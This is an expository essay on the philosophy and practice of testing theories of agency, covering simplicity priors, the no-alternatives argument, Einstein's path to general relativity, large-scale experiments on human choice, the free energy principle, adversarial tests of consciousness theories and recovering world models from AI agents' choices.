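Bayes' rule gives the same result if a theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit of length, as AIXI's starting weights do. The complicated rule starts 40 bits behind. The first 100 choices provide 26 bits of evidence for it, which isn't enough, but 1,000 provide 282. If two theories fit equally well, the shorter one stays ahead however many observations we collect.

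### Why the language matters

Like the length of AIXI's programs, the length of a theory depends on the language used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the mid-20th century with an example about the colour of emeralds, which we can adapt to AI. Here are two theories about a chatbot:

- A: The model is honest.
- B: The model is honest before 2030 and dishonest afterwards.

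In a language of 32 words, each word takes 5 bits. Theory A has four words and theory B has nine, so they take 20 and 45 bits. The 25-bit difference favours A by about 34 million to 1, although both theories predict the same answers until 2030.

A language could have the word "honeful", which means honest before 2030 and dishonest afterwards, and "dishoneful", which means the reverse. In this language, B is "The model is honeful", and A is "The model is honeful before 2030 and dishoneful afterwards". The odds are now 34 million to 1 in favour of B.

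Changing the language has a limited effect on the length of a theory's shortest description. We can always translate a theory by first writing out a dictionary, so its shortest description grows by at most the length of the dictionary. If the dictionary takes 500 bits in each direction, a theory that is 10,000 bits shorter than its rival in one language is at least 9,000 bits shorter in the other, but a difference of 25 bits could easily disappear.

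Rival theories of intelligence may be this close. The claim that capable systems pursue a single goal takes few bits in a language with a basic word for "goal". In a language whose basic words describe circuits and training data, defining "goal" might take thousands of bits, and the claim that a system's errors are scattered might be shorter.

Goodman's answer was to favour words that people have long used to make successful predictions, such as "honest" rather than "honeful". If that is why simplicity is a good guide, our reasons for trusting it come partly from past observations. The word "goal" has long been useful for predicting what people and animals do, but it has no such record with machines more capable than people.

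### Searching for rivals and finding none

A theory can also seem more credible because nobody has found another that works. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under certain assumptions, this failure to find an alternative is a good reason to have more confidence in the theory. One of their examples is string theory, which is meant to describe all the forces of nature together. Present experiments are far from able to detect its distinctive effects.

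The proof concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. A rival is a theory that meets the same requirements and fits the same data but predicts different results for some future experiments. Versions that differ only in the value of a parameter count as one theory. For example, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism because they knew of no alternative to it, but they were less confident in any specific version.

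Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

- A larger number of rivals never makes the theory more likely to be adequate.
- A larger number of rivals never makes a search for them more likely to fail, and a harder problem never makes it less likely to fail.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- If we already knew the number of rivals, a failed search would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
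- For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes the theory more likely to be adequate and also makes a failed search more likely.

A failed search for rivals therefore raises the probability of the theory. The proof compares the possible numbers of rivals two at a time. With the smaller number, the theory is at least as probable and the search is at least as likely to fail, so a failed search shifts probability towards the smaller numbers. This holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, unless we are certain that there are.

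The amount of support depends on the quality of the search. In an invented example, a theory has either no rivals or nine, with equal probability. It is certain to be right if it has none and has a 10% chance if it has nine, so it starts with a probability of 0.55. Researchers then search for rivals and find none. If a search would miss all nine 80% of the time, the probability of finding none is

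0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

The probability that there are no rivals rises to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the probability of the theory becomes 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.1, or 0.60.

| Chance of missing all nine rivals | Probability of the theory after finding none |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| Unknown, with 80% and 10% equally likely | 0.72 |

In the last row, the failed search also raises the probability that the search was poor from 0.50 to 0.62. Dawid and colleagues recognise that finding no rivals may show only that the question is too hard for present-day science.

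### Objections from philosophers and physicists

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the original defence assumes the number of rivals is independent of the problem's complexity. This assumption could fail if complicated problems tend to have more possible solutions. Herzberg also proves a more general theorem.

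*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports another objection, from the philosopher Tushar Menon. He argued that a failed search for rivals gives significant support only if the prior probabilities are implausibly fine-tuned. If the chance of no rivals in the example is 1% instead of 50%, even the better search raises the theory's probability only from 0.11 to 0.18. Dawid replied that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field.

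Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating these priors from the field's record. If similar theories have often made correct predictions, those theories probably had few rivals. Philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing, so Dawid and colleagues accept that data can't show how much a failed search for rivals supports them. The same is true of decision theories when philosophers treat them as standards of rational choice.

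Some physicists deny that the premise is true of string theory. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), Carlo Rovelli says that alternatives exist, and that arguments of this kind are useful for a first appraisal but too weak to make a theory reliable. He warns that scientists who have devoted their lives to a theory use such arguments to hold on to it when experiments count against it. Van Dongen reports in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) that Rovelli and Lee Smolin also claim the same arguments support their own theory, loop quantum gravity, equally well.

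Van Dongen adds that competition for funding can reward researchers who agree with the majority, and so make it seem that there is no alternative. This makes a search for rivals less informative. For example, if two groups would each miss the nine rivals 32% of the time and they work independently, both will miss them only about 10% of the time, and finding none raises the theory's probability to 0.92. If the groups think so alike that they always miss the same rivals, it rises only to 0.78.

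In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti observes that careful scientists usually make the weaker claim that their theory is the best of the known alternatives or the only one left. He argues for deliberately developing more rivals. A theory would then gain support by surviving a serious search for alternatives.

Even a long search can miss the right theory. Physicists went about two centuries without a serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity before Einstein found one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, argues that it reveals something deep about science. Agent foundations has had far fewer researchers than physics, and they have searched for much less time, so the absence of a known rival to one of their theories should be treated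 as only weak evidence for it.

### Einstein's wrong theory

Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein reached general relativity with almost no experimental data. In this account, Einstein studied the laws physicists already had and worked out what properties a new law should have. For example, he thought that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was. He then wrote down the simplest theory with those properties and used Mercury's orbit only to check it.

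Yudkowsky explains this as Occam's razor applied to the general character of physical laws. Einstein had learned from known laws which kinds of equation to expect, so he had far fewer candidates to consider. Yudkowsky also claims that Einstein made no mistakes that would have needed more experimental evidence to correct.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed this in the comments, writing that Einstein took a long detour between 1913 and 1915 because of his "hole argument", and returned partly because his predicted value for Mercury was too small by a factor of 2. Aaronson received the reply "Correction accepted."

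Einstein wanted equations that keep the same form in every system of coordinates, but he settled for less general ones because of a flawed argument, known as the hole argument. He imagined a region of space and time with no matter in it. Under the equations he wanted, the same matter outside this hole was compatible with several mathematically different gravitational fields inside it, so he concluded that the equations couldn't determine what would happen. His mistake was to treat these fields as different physical situations, when they were one situation with its points labelled differently.

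Historians largely support Aaronson. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit is a slow turning of about 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes a manuscript, mostly from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated how much of this turning Einstein's 1913 *Entwurf* ("draft") theory could explain. The theory accounted for only 18 arcseconds. Einstein had therefore tested an early version of general relativity against Mercury's orbit more than two years before he finished the theory.

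But Mercury didn't make Einstein drop the draft theory at once. The historian Galina Weinstein, in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), writes that he kept quiet about the result and went on working. In *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012), she dates his final decision to about the start of October 1915. By then, the physicist Paul Hertz had also challenged the hole argument. Einstein later listed Mercury as one of three problems with the theory. Another was that his mathematical conditions didn't single out his equations, though he had believed they did.

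On 18 November 1915, before he had the final version of his equations, Einstein presented a calculation that gave 43 arcseconds. Weinstein's *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) explains that he could do it quickly because he reused his work with Besso.

Suppose the observed value for Mercury was 45 arcseconds, with a typical error of 5. If nothing else affected the orbit, the likelihood ratio favouring the new theory over the draft is about 2 million, or 21 bits. But some astronomers attributed the orbit's turning to dust near the Sun. If there was a 10% chance that dust contributed, and any contribution from 0 to 50 arcseconds was equally likely, the ratio falls to about 34, or 5 bits. Einstein could therefore reasonably keep working on the draft theory, though he should have trusted it much less.

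Another commenter on *Einstein's Speed* points out that general relativity had no adjustable parameters, so Einstein couldn't have tuned it to fit the evidence. The same commenter notes that Einstein had earlier published a wrong prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight, and that luck prevented several expeditions from testing it. That prediction, from 1911, was about half the value he reached in 1915. When astronomers measured the bending in 1919, they tested the corrected figure.

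Einstein's reasoning produced two theories that he took seriously, and he needed observations and criticism to find out which was wrong. This makes general relativity a poor model for working entirely alone. *A note about differential technological development* says it is hard to get anything like general relativity unless a researcher retreats "to a mountain lair for a handful of years". Einstein did spend years on the problem, but Besso's calculations and Hertz's criticism helped him.

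Einstein later spent many years looking for a unified field theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism. Van Dongen says that this search was mainly mathematical, usually had no concrete empirical input and produced no observable predictions. Einstein had come to believe that "the only reliable source of truth can be found in mathematical simplicity", but he did not find the theory he wanted. One person's career can't prove that the lack of data caused this failure, since unification may simply have been harder than his earlier problem. It does show that his taste for simplicity was not enough by itself.

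Yudkowsky advises against relying on this way of working unless experiments are very costly or dangerous. Experiments on highly capable AI could be both, so there may be a good reason to try it, but that doesn't make it any more likely to succeed.

### Is agency like computation?

Altair thinks agent foundations can make progress without experiments for now. In chemistry, he says, everyday observations are consistent with many possible laws, so researchers need more data. With AI, he says, we already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out their consequences. He believes a lifetime among people has given him enough information about agents, and that he needs to understand that information better.

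A computation is the same whether a person, a set of gears or an electronic chip carries it out, and Altair's comparison with the theory of computation depends on his view that agents share this feature. This meant that once researchers had the right definition of computation, they could prove results about it without checking any machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have found this theory, because Archimedes had no experience of computing machines. But he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, could have found it without inventing the transistor. More recently, researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

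Altair also suggests that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, disagreed. As dsj remembered it, Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and his theory happened to be useful later. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about this. If the commenters are right, the case still shows that mathematics can come before machines, but it is weaker evidence that someone can set out to produce the theory a future technology will need.

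The anonymous critic who earlier questioned the neatness of computation quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who suspects that some subjects, such as consciousness, may have no single correct theory. The critic adds that even the theory of computation needs information from outside. A proof that an algorithm is efficient for large problems may be useless in practice if the algorithm has a huge fixed overhead, and we have to look at real problems to find out.

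In the 1930s, Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. People looking for rivals had found the same theory again, which is good evidence that the idea is natural. Definitions of rational choice haven't yet converged like this, since causal, evidential and functional decision theory still recommend different acts. Altair's comparison would be much stronger if independent definitions of an agent began to converge.

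Altair says he can't usefully experiment on existing AI models because they don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. The critic replies that people are generally intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and that current models are cheap to test. If a theory applies to neither, people can't discover its mistakes before they rely on it. Such a theory may also not apply to the first powerful AI systems, which could be as disorderly as people. A theory should at least explain which parts of human behaviour are agent-like.

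Altair answered that by "experiments" he didn't mean all contact with reality. The commenter Cole Wyeth offered an early example involving current systems. He had predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting the output of random programs without special training, and he says they apparently are. He calls the connection with theory very loose, but the example shows that this kind of work can lead to predictions about existing models.

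### Ideas that came before experiments

The commenter aysja defends theoretical work by listing important ideas that people first reached by reasoning. Besides the examples given earlier, the list includes formal logic, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and the physicist Leo Szilard's work on Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, which seems to produce useful energy without using any. Szilard argued that the demon must use energy to get the information it needs.

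Rolf Landauer later argued that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Another physicist on the list, Erwin Schrödinger, predicted that the material of heredity would be an aperiodic crystal, a solid whose parts are ordered but don't simply repeat. This describes DNA well. The table gives the time between some famous proposals and observations that supported them. Van Dongen uses the case of Copernicus to argue against dismissing a theory because nobody can test it yet.

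| Proposal | Year | Later observation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus: the planets go round the Sun | 1543 | Phases of Venus, 1610 | 67 years |
| Schrödinger: heredity depends on an aperiodic crystal | 1944 | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 9 years |
| Landauer: erasing information releases heat | 1961 | Direct measurement, 2012 | 51 years |

The table lists only successes. The critic of Altair's post replies that the ideas succeeded because scientists compared early versions with experiments, then corrected or abandoned those versions. The critic also objects to treating philosophy and mathematics as one method. Most of the examples came from thinking about how a concept relates to things people can observe, and proving theorems about an arbitrary model doesn't involve that.

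The list also mixes definitions with claims about the world. Turing's machine is a definition, and would be good mathematics even if nobody had built a computer. Landauer's limit is a claim about physical devices that a measurement could have shown to be wrong. Agent foundations could produce a useful definition of an agent without experiments, but evidence could still show that trained AI systems don't fit it. Physicists could wait 51 years for a direct test of Landauer's limit because nobody's safety depended on it. AI developers may have to decide much sooner whether to rely on a theory of agents.

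## Experiments on people and brains

Psychologists and neuroscientists rarely have to wait decades to test a theory, because their subjects already exist. They can offer people thousands of choices or record their brain activity, then compare the results with each theory's predictions. Even so, they have found it hard to distinguish a correct theory from one flexible enough to fit any result.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

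Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known rival to expected utility theory as a description of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people think of outcomes as gains or losses, dislike losing a sum more than they like gaining it, and treat small probabilities as if they were larger.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested these theories on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants chose one gamble from each pair they saw, and the experimenters paid them for one choice picked at random.

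Peterson and colleagues tested whole classes of theory instead of one formula at a time. For expected utility theory, they trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted people's choices. If even that function predicts badly, another is unlikely to make the theory predict well. The table shows how often each class correctly predicted the gamble most people chose, in pairs that the researchers had not used for training.

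| Class of theory | What it allows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function for money | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Also any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | The value of a gamble may depend on the other gamble | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility functions and two weightings, mixed to suit the pair | 84.15% |

Predictions improved most when the value of one gamble could depend on the other. This counts against expected utility theory, prospect theory and any other theory in which people value each gamble separately, including ones nobody has proposed yet. Peterson and colleagues also checked 21 other well-known theories, and none predicted better than prospect theory. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of choice but agree little about which is best, according to a commentary on the study quoted by the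 NOMIS Foundation, which helped to fund the study.

Small experiments may explain why the disagreement lasted. The gap between expected utility theory and the unrestricted network is 3.4 percentage points, or about one pair of gambles in 30. Influential earlier papers used only a few dozen pairs, too few to detect such a gap reliably. When Peterson and colleagues trained their networks on as little data as earlier researchers had, formulas devised by people tended to predict better. With more data, the networks tended to predict better. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because data were scarce, and the same could be true of theories about AI.

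The mixture of theories predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. It applies forms of expected utility theory and prospect theory to different pairs of gambles. The older theories were therefore partly right, but it was a mistake to apply any one of them to every pair. The main findings also held for a new group of participants and 1,000 further pairs. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found a similar result in more than 2,400 two-player games, where a neural network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories.

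All this is evidence about expected utility theory as a description of people, not as a standard of rational choice.

### How much is there left to predict?

We can't judge an accuracy of 82% without knowing how predictable the choices are. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that an accuracy of 55% would be very impressive for movements in the stock market but very poor for the movement of the Earth. They propose a measure that takes this into account:

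completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

Suppose a naive prediction has an error of 100, a theory has an error of 60, and the best possible predictor has an error of 50. The theory removes 40 of the 50 units of error that can be removed, so it is 80% complete.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error by predicting each person's answer from the answers other people gave to the same question. With enough data, no theory that uses only the details of the question can do better. The remaining error comes from differences between people, or from things the researchers didn't measure.

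One of their datasets records how much guaranteed money people would accept in place of a gamble. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) reports results for 25 gambles from it. Predicting that people value a gamble at its average payoff gives an error of 98.32, cumulative prospect theory (the modern version of the theory) gives 63.75, and the best possible predictor gives about 61.87. Cumulative prospect theory is therefore 95% complete. The best model that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tried for how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, is only 24% complete.

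A low score means the information researchers already have contains patterns they haven't found. With a score of 95%, they would need new information, such as facts about each person, to predict much better. But the score applies only to the questions in the experiment, and the same theory can score very differently on other questions.

### Testing a theory on invented data

A theory can be nearly complete because it is right, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang distinguish these cases by fitting the theory to random, invented answers. The answers obey a few basic rules, such as that raising a prize never makes a gamble worth less. In the published version of their paper, they define restrictiveness as

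restrictiveness = theory's average error on invented data / naive prediction's average error on invented data

A score of 0 means the theory fits any data, and a score of 1 means it fits invented data no better than the naive prediction does.

A good theory needs to be complete and restrictive. A table that copied the average answer to each question would be 100% complete, but its restrictiveness would be 0 because it would fit invented answers equally well. The naive prediction has a restrictiveness of 1 but a completeness of 0. A theory that scores well on both fits how people behave and would not have fitted most other ways they might have behaved.

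The version of prospect theory that they tested values a gamble with a larger prize z₁ and a smaller prize z₂ as

value = w(p) × z₁^α + (1 − w(p)) × z₂^α

w(p) = ηp^γ / (ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the probability of the larger prize, and w(p) is the weight that a person gives it. The parameter α controls how fast the value of money grows, while γ and η control how a person distorts probabilities. If α and η are 1 and γ is 0.5, a 10% chance gets a weight of 25%, so someone would value a 10% chance of winning $100 at $25. They would value a 90% chance at only $75.

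The 2020 draft, which calculated the ratio for each invented dataset and then took the average, gives these scores:

| Parameters the theory can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 95% | 0.29 |
| γ and η | 91% | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory achieves about 71% of the possible improvement even on random answers. It does better on real answers, so it has captured something about people, but much of its success is due to flexibility. Adding α to the other two parameters raises completeness by only 4 points and makes the theory much less restrictive. Counting parameters isn't enough to measure flexibility, since three can fit most invented data quite well.

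These scores let researchers choose a theory's parameters after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws the parameters from values that are plausible given earlier studies, without fitting them to the answers used for scoring. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it had with fitted parameters, and expected utility theory keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that would disappoint them, keeps only 3%.

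Einsiedler also finds that the formulas alone rule out little behaviour, but restricting their parameters to values researchers consider plausible rules out most of what remains. A flexible theory can therefore make firm predictions if its supporters commit to parameter values in advance. Supporters of the hot mess theory could do the same by stating how fast they expect coherence to fall.

### The free energy principle

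The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle covers far more than choices between gambles. It starts from the fact that living things don't drift at random through all their possible states, but work to stay in the states in which they can survive. Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, describes it as an approach to living systems based on information theory. The quantity that a system is supposed to minimise is

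free energy = surprise + error in beliefs

Surprise measures how improbable an observation is under the system's model of the world. The error is the distance between the system's beliefs about the causes of the observation and the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. For example, if the model gives an observation a probability of 1/4, the surprise is 2 bits. Suppose Bayes' rule would then make one cause 80% probable and another 20%, but the system treats them as equally likely. The error adds 0.32 bits, so the free energy is 2.32 bits. The system can reduce its free energy by correcting its beliefs, or by acting to get observations that its model makes more probable.

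The free energy principle doesn't specify an animal's model, so an animal that runs from a noise and one that stays can both be minimising free energy if their models predict different things. Similarly, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its supporters, including Friston, accept this. But he says the same is true of any proved theorem, so this alone doesn't make the principle useless. One commenter on the post thinks the principle restates physical laws and is useful only if it makes their consequences easier to work out.

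*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* concludes that none of Byrnes's criticisms is both valid and strong. It defends active inference, a theory of behaviour based on the principle, by comparing it to Newton's mechanics, which is still useful although physicists have replaced it as a fundamental theory.

In *The math is not the territory*, Andrews (2021) argues that both admirers and critics of the principle have largely misunderstood it. Andrews distinguishes a model's structure (its mathematics) from its construal (the account of what the mathematics represents). Andrews thinks critics are wrong to demand falsifiable predictions from the principle itself, because an experiment can show something to be false only after someone has built a model from the principle and said what each part represents.

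Philosophers also disagree about what such a model represents. Van Es regards the models as tools that scientists use to understand organisms, not as something the organisms use. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) replies to critics who say the principle's users confuse a map with the territory it describes.

The most direct experiments use neurons grown in a dish. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, researchers stimulated neurons with mixtures of signals from hidden sources, and the neurons learned to respond to particular sources. The task is like picking out one voice when two people talk at once. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, calculated how an ideal Bayesian observer would represent the sources and tested whether the recorded responses matched.

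Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, again using signals from two hidden sources. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of such work, calls the 2023 experiment the most direct evidence yet that these networks perform approximate Bayesian inference.

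The experiments could have produced evidence against particular models, because the neurons might not have learned to separate the sources. But if they hadn't, a supporter could have rejected the model of the neurons and kept the principle. An observation can support a claim only if its absence would have counted against that claim, so the result is much stronger evidence for the model than for the principle, despite the title of the 2023 paper.

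The source separation study attributes the learning to a form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between neurons that are active together become stronger. A theory of Hebbian learning that doesn't mention free energy might therefore predict the same specialisation. To distinguish it from the free energy theory, researchers would need to measure something for which the two theories predict different values.

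### Two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on a test before anyone knows the result. The Cogitate Consortium organised one to test two theories of consciousness. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. Under global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network broadcasts it across the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important.

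Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the design of the experiments in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the main results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). Researchers who supported neither theory ran the experiments, using pass and fail criteria that supporters of both had approved.

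The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which follows blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For both kinds of scan, the researchers developed their analysis on a third of the usable data and tested the predictions on the rest.

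| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what someone sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front too | Category at both; orientation mostly at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back; no second burst at the front |
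| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front with other areas, briefly | Neither prediction held on the agreed measure |

The missing burst is a serious problem for the workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted pattern, but the same analysis found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory passed the duration test, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back had activity that lasted as long as the image. Its main failure was that the lasting synchronisation it predicted did not appear.

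Some of these failures are stronger evidence than others. Ferrante and colleagues report Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that here measure how much more probable the data are if there is no effect than if there is one. In the electrode data, the factors range from 5.11 to 8.65 (2.4 to 3.1 bits) for the absence of information about a face's orientation at the front of the brain. They range from 1.15 to 4.9 (0.2 to 2.3 bits) for the absence of the synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted. A second measure of connections between areas, which was not the agreed one, fitted the workspace theory better.

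The consortium didn't declare a winner, and each side published its own interpretation alongside the consortium's. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters also published a separate reading of the data. Both theories can still be defended. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where integrated information theory predicted synchronisation, compared with 472 at the front, so the experiment could have missed it. Supporters of the workspace theory could say that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what we experience, such as categories, but Ferrante and colleagues point out that this might mean redefining that region's role.

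Either side could also keep its mathematics and change its claim about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't easily test the mathematical cores directly, so they tested claims about where and when the brain implements them. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks the core of the workspace theory has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, they think there is a 70% chance that its supporters have correctly described how the brain implements it. The second burst has a 95% chance of appearing if both are right and a 20% chance otherwise. If it doesn't appear, the probability of the core falls to 26%. It would have fallen to 6% if this person had been certain of the description.

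Some theories outside the test make some of the same predictions. Certain higher-order theories also hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies what we consciously see, so the result counts against them too. If the prediction had succeeded, it would not have distinguished them from the workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the measurements are a bigger problem than the vagueness of the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests on animals. Such tests can include recordings from single neurons, which the study of people lacked.

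### Using these methods on future machines

We can estimate how restrictive a theory is before the machines it describes exist, because the estimate needs only hypothetical results. Suppose researchers plan to measure coherence in five AI models of increasing size. Ignoring ties, there are 120 possible orders for the results. A theory that coherence always falls with size allows only one. A theory that coherence falls up to some size and then rises, with the turning point anywhere, allows 16. If each theory divides its probability equally between the orders it allows, a steady fall would favour the first theory by 16 to 1, or 4 bits.

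This way of counting exact fits follows a 1991 proposal by the economist Reinhard Selten. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang prefer to measure average error, because a theory can miss most results but only by a little. They describe two hypothetical models that each fit half of all possible datasets exactly. One has a restrictiveness of 0.30, but the other has only 0.02 because it is always close to fitting.

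Completeness is harder to use, since researchers need real data to estimate the lowest possible error. They can ask an existing model the same question thousands of times, but they can't collect answers from a model that nobody has built. Large samples can also be misleading. Cogitate studied 256 different brains, whereas 256 copies of one AI model are more like one person answering 256 times.

Einsiedler's method also requires a theory's supporters to state which situations it covers. They get no credit for including a situation where the theory rules nothing out and predicts no better than a naive guess. A supporter of consistent pursuit would have to say whether the theory covers current chatbots, future systems or both. If it covers only future systems, tests on current chatbots can't count for or against it.

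Rival theorists can agree on a test before a new model is released. Forecasters have already tried an adversarial collaboration on the risks of AI. Supporters of consistent pursuit and supporters of the hot mess theory could choose the tasks and the measure of coherence together, and each side could state the result it expects. Each side should also write down which assumption it would give up if its prediction failed. Otherwise the losing side could keep its theory and blame the measure of coherence, just as either side in the Cogitate study could blame its account of the brain.

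## Experiments on AI models

AI models are easier to test than people. An experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times, or change one sentence of the question and keep everything else the same. But theories of agency don't mention chatbots, so the experimenter has to get from a theory to a measurement:

1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be wrong.
2. Add a bridge assumption that connects the claim to something measurable.
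3. Work out a result that the claim makes probable and a rival makes improbable.
4. Measure it.

The hard part is usually finding a result that distinguishes the claim from its rival. Suppose a chatbot says it wants to keep running. It may want this, or it may be copying robots in science fiction, and both explanations predict the same words. If it also did better work whenever good work would keep it running, copying would be a less likely explanation.

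### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A world model is a set of predictions about what will happen after each action an agent could take. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because an agent can react directly to what it senses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent good enough at reaching distant goals must have learned one, because an observer can work out how the agent's environment behaves from its choices alone.

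In their setting, P is the probability that a certain action in one state of the environment leads to a certain other state. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.
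- A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a switch, or a choice between several such series. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest series.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

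The table gives this limit for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals (n) | Shortfall from the best agent (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.07 |

The first row is useless, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that succeeds at goals with 1,001 steps only a tenth as often as the best agent must have a model as accurate as that of a perfect agent at goals with 101 steps.

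The observer recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a button sometimes turns on a light. For different values of k, the observer asks the agent to press the button 100 times and make the light come on either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If it chooses "more than k" up to k = 30 and "at most k" from 31 onwards, the light probably comes on about 31% of the time. An agent that switched at a very different number would fail too often to meet the third assumption.

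Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from an agent whose goal depends only on the result of its next action, even if it always chooses the best action. This makes their theorem more informative than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which supposedly showed that any controller of a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that the controller doesn't act at random, and a controller that did the same thing in every state would satisfy it.

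The method was tested in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random actions could reach deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals, so quadrupling the depth halved the error. The method therefore works for some agents that don't meet its assumptions, at least in a very small environment.

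A follower of Brooks could accept all this because, as Richens and colleagues point out, they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right response to every goal would pass the same test. Researchers who look inside an agent to learn how it works often train a second program to read the state of the environment from the agent's internal activity, but it can then be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the second program.

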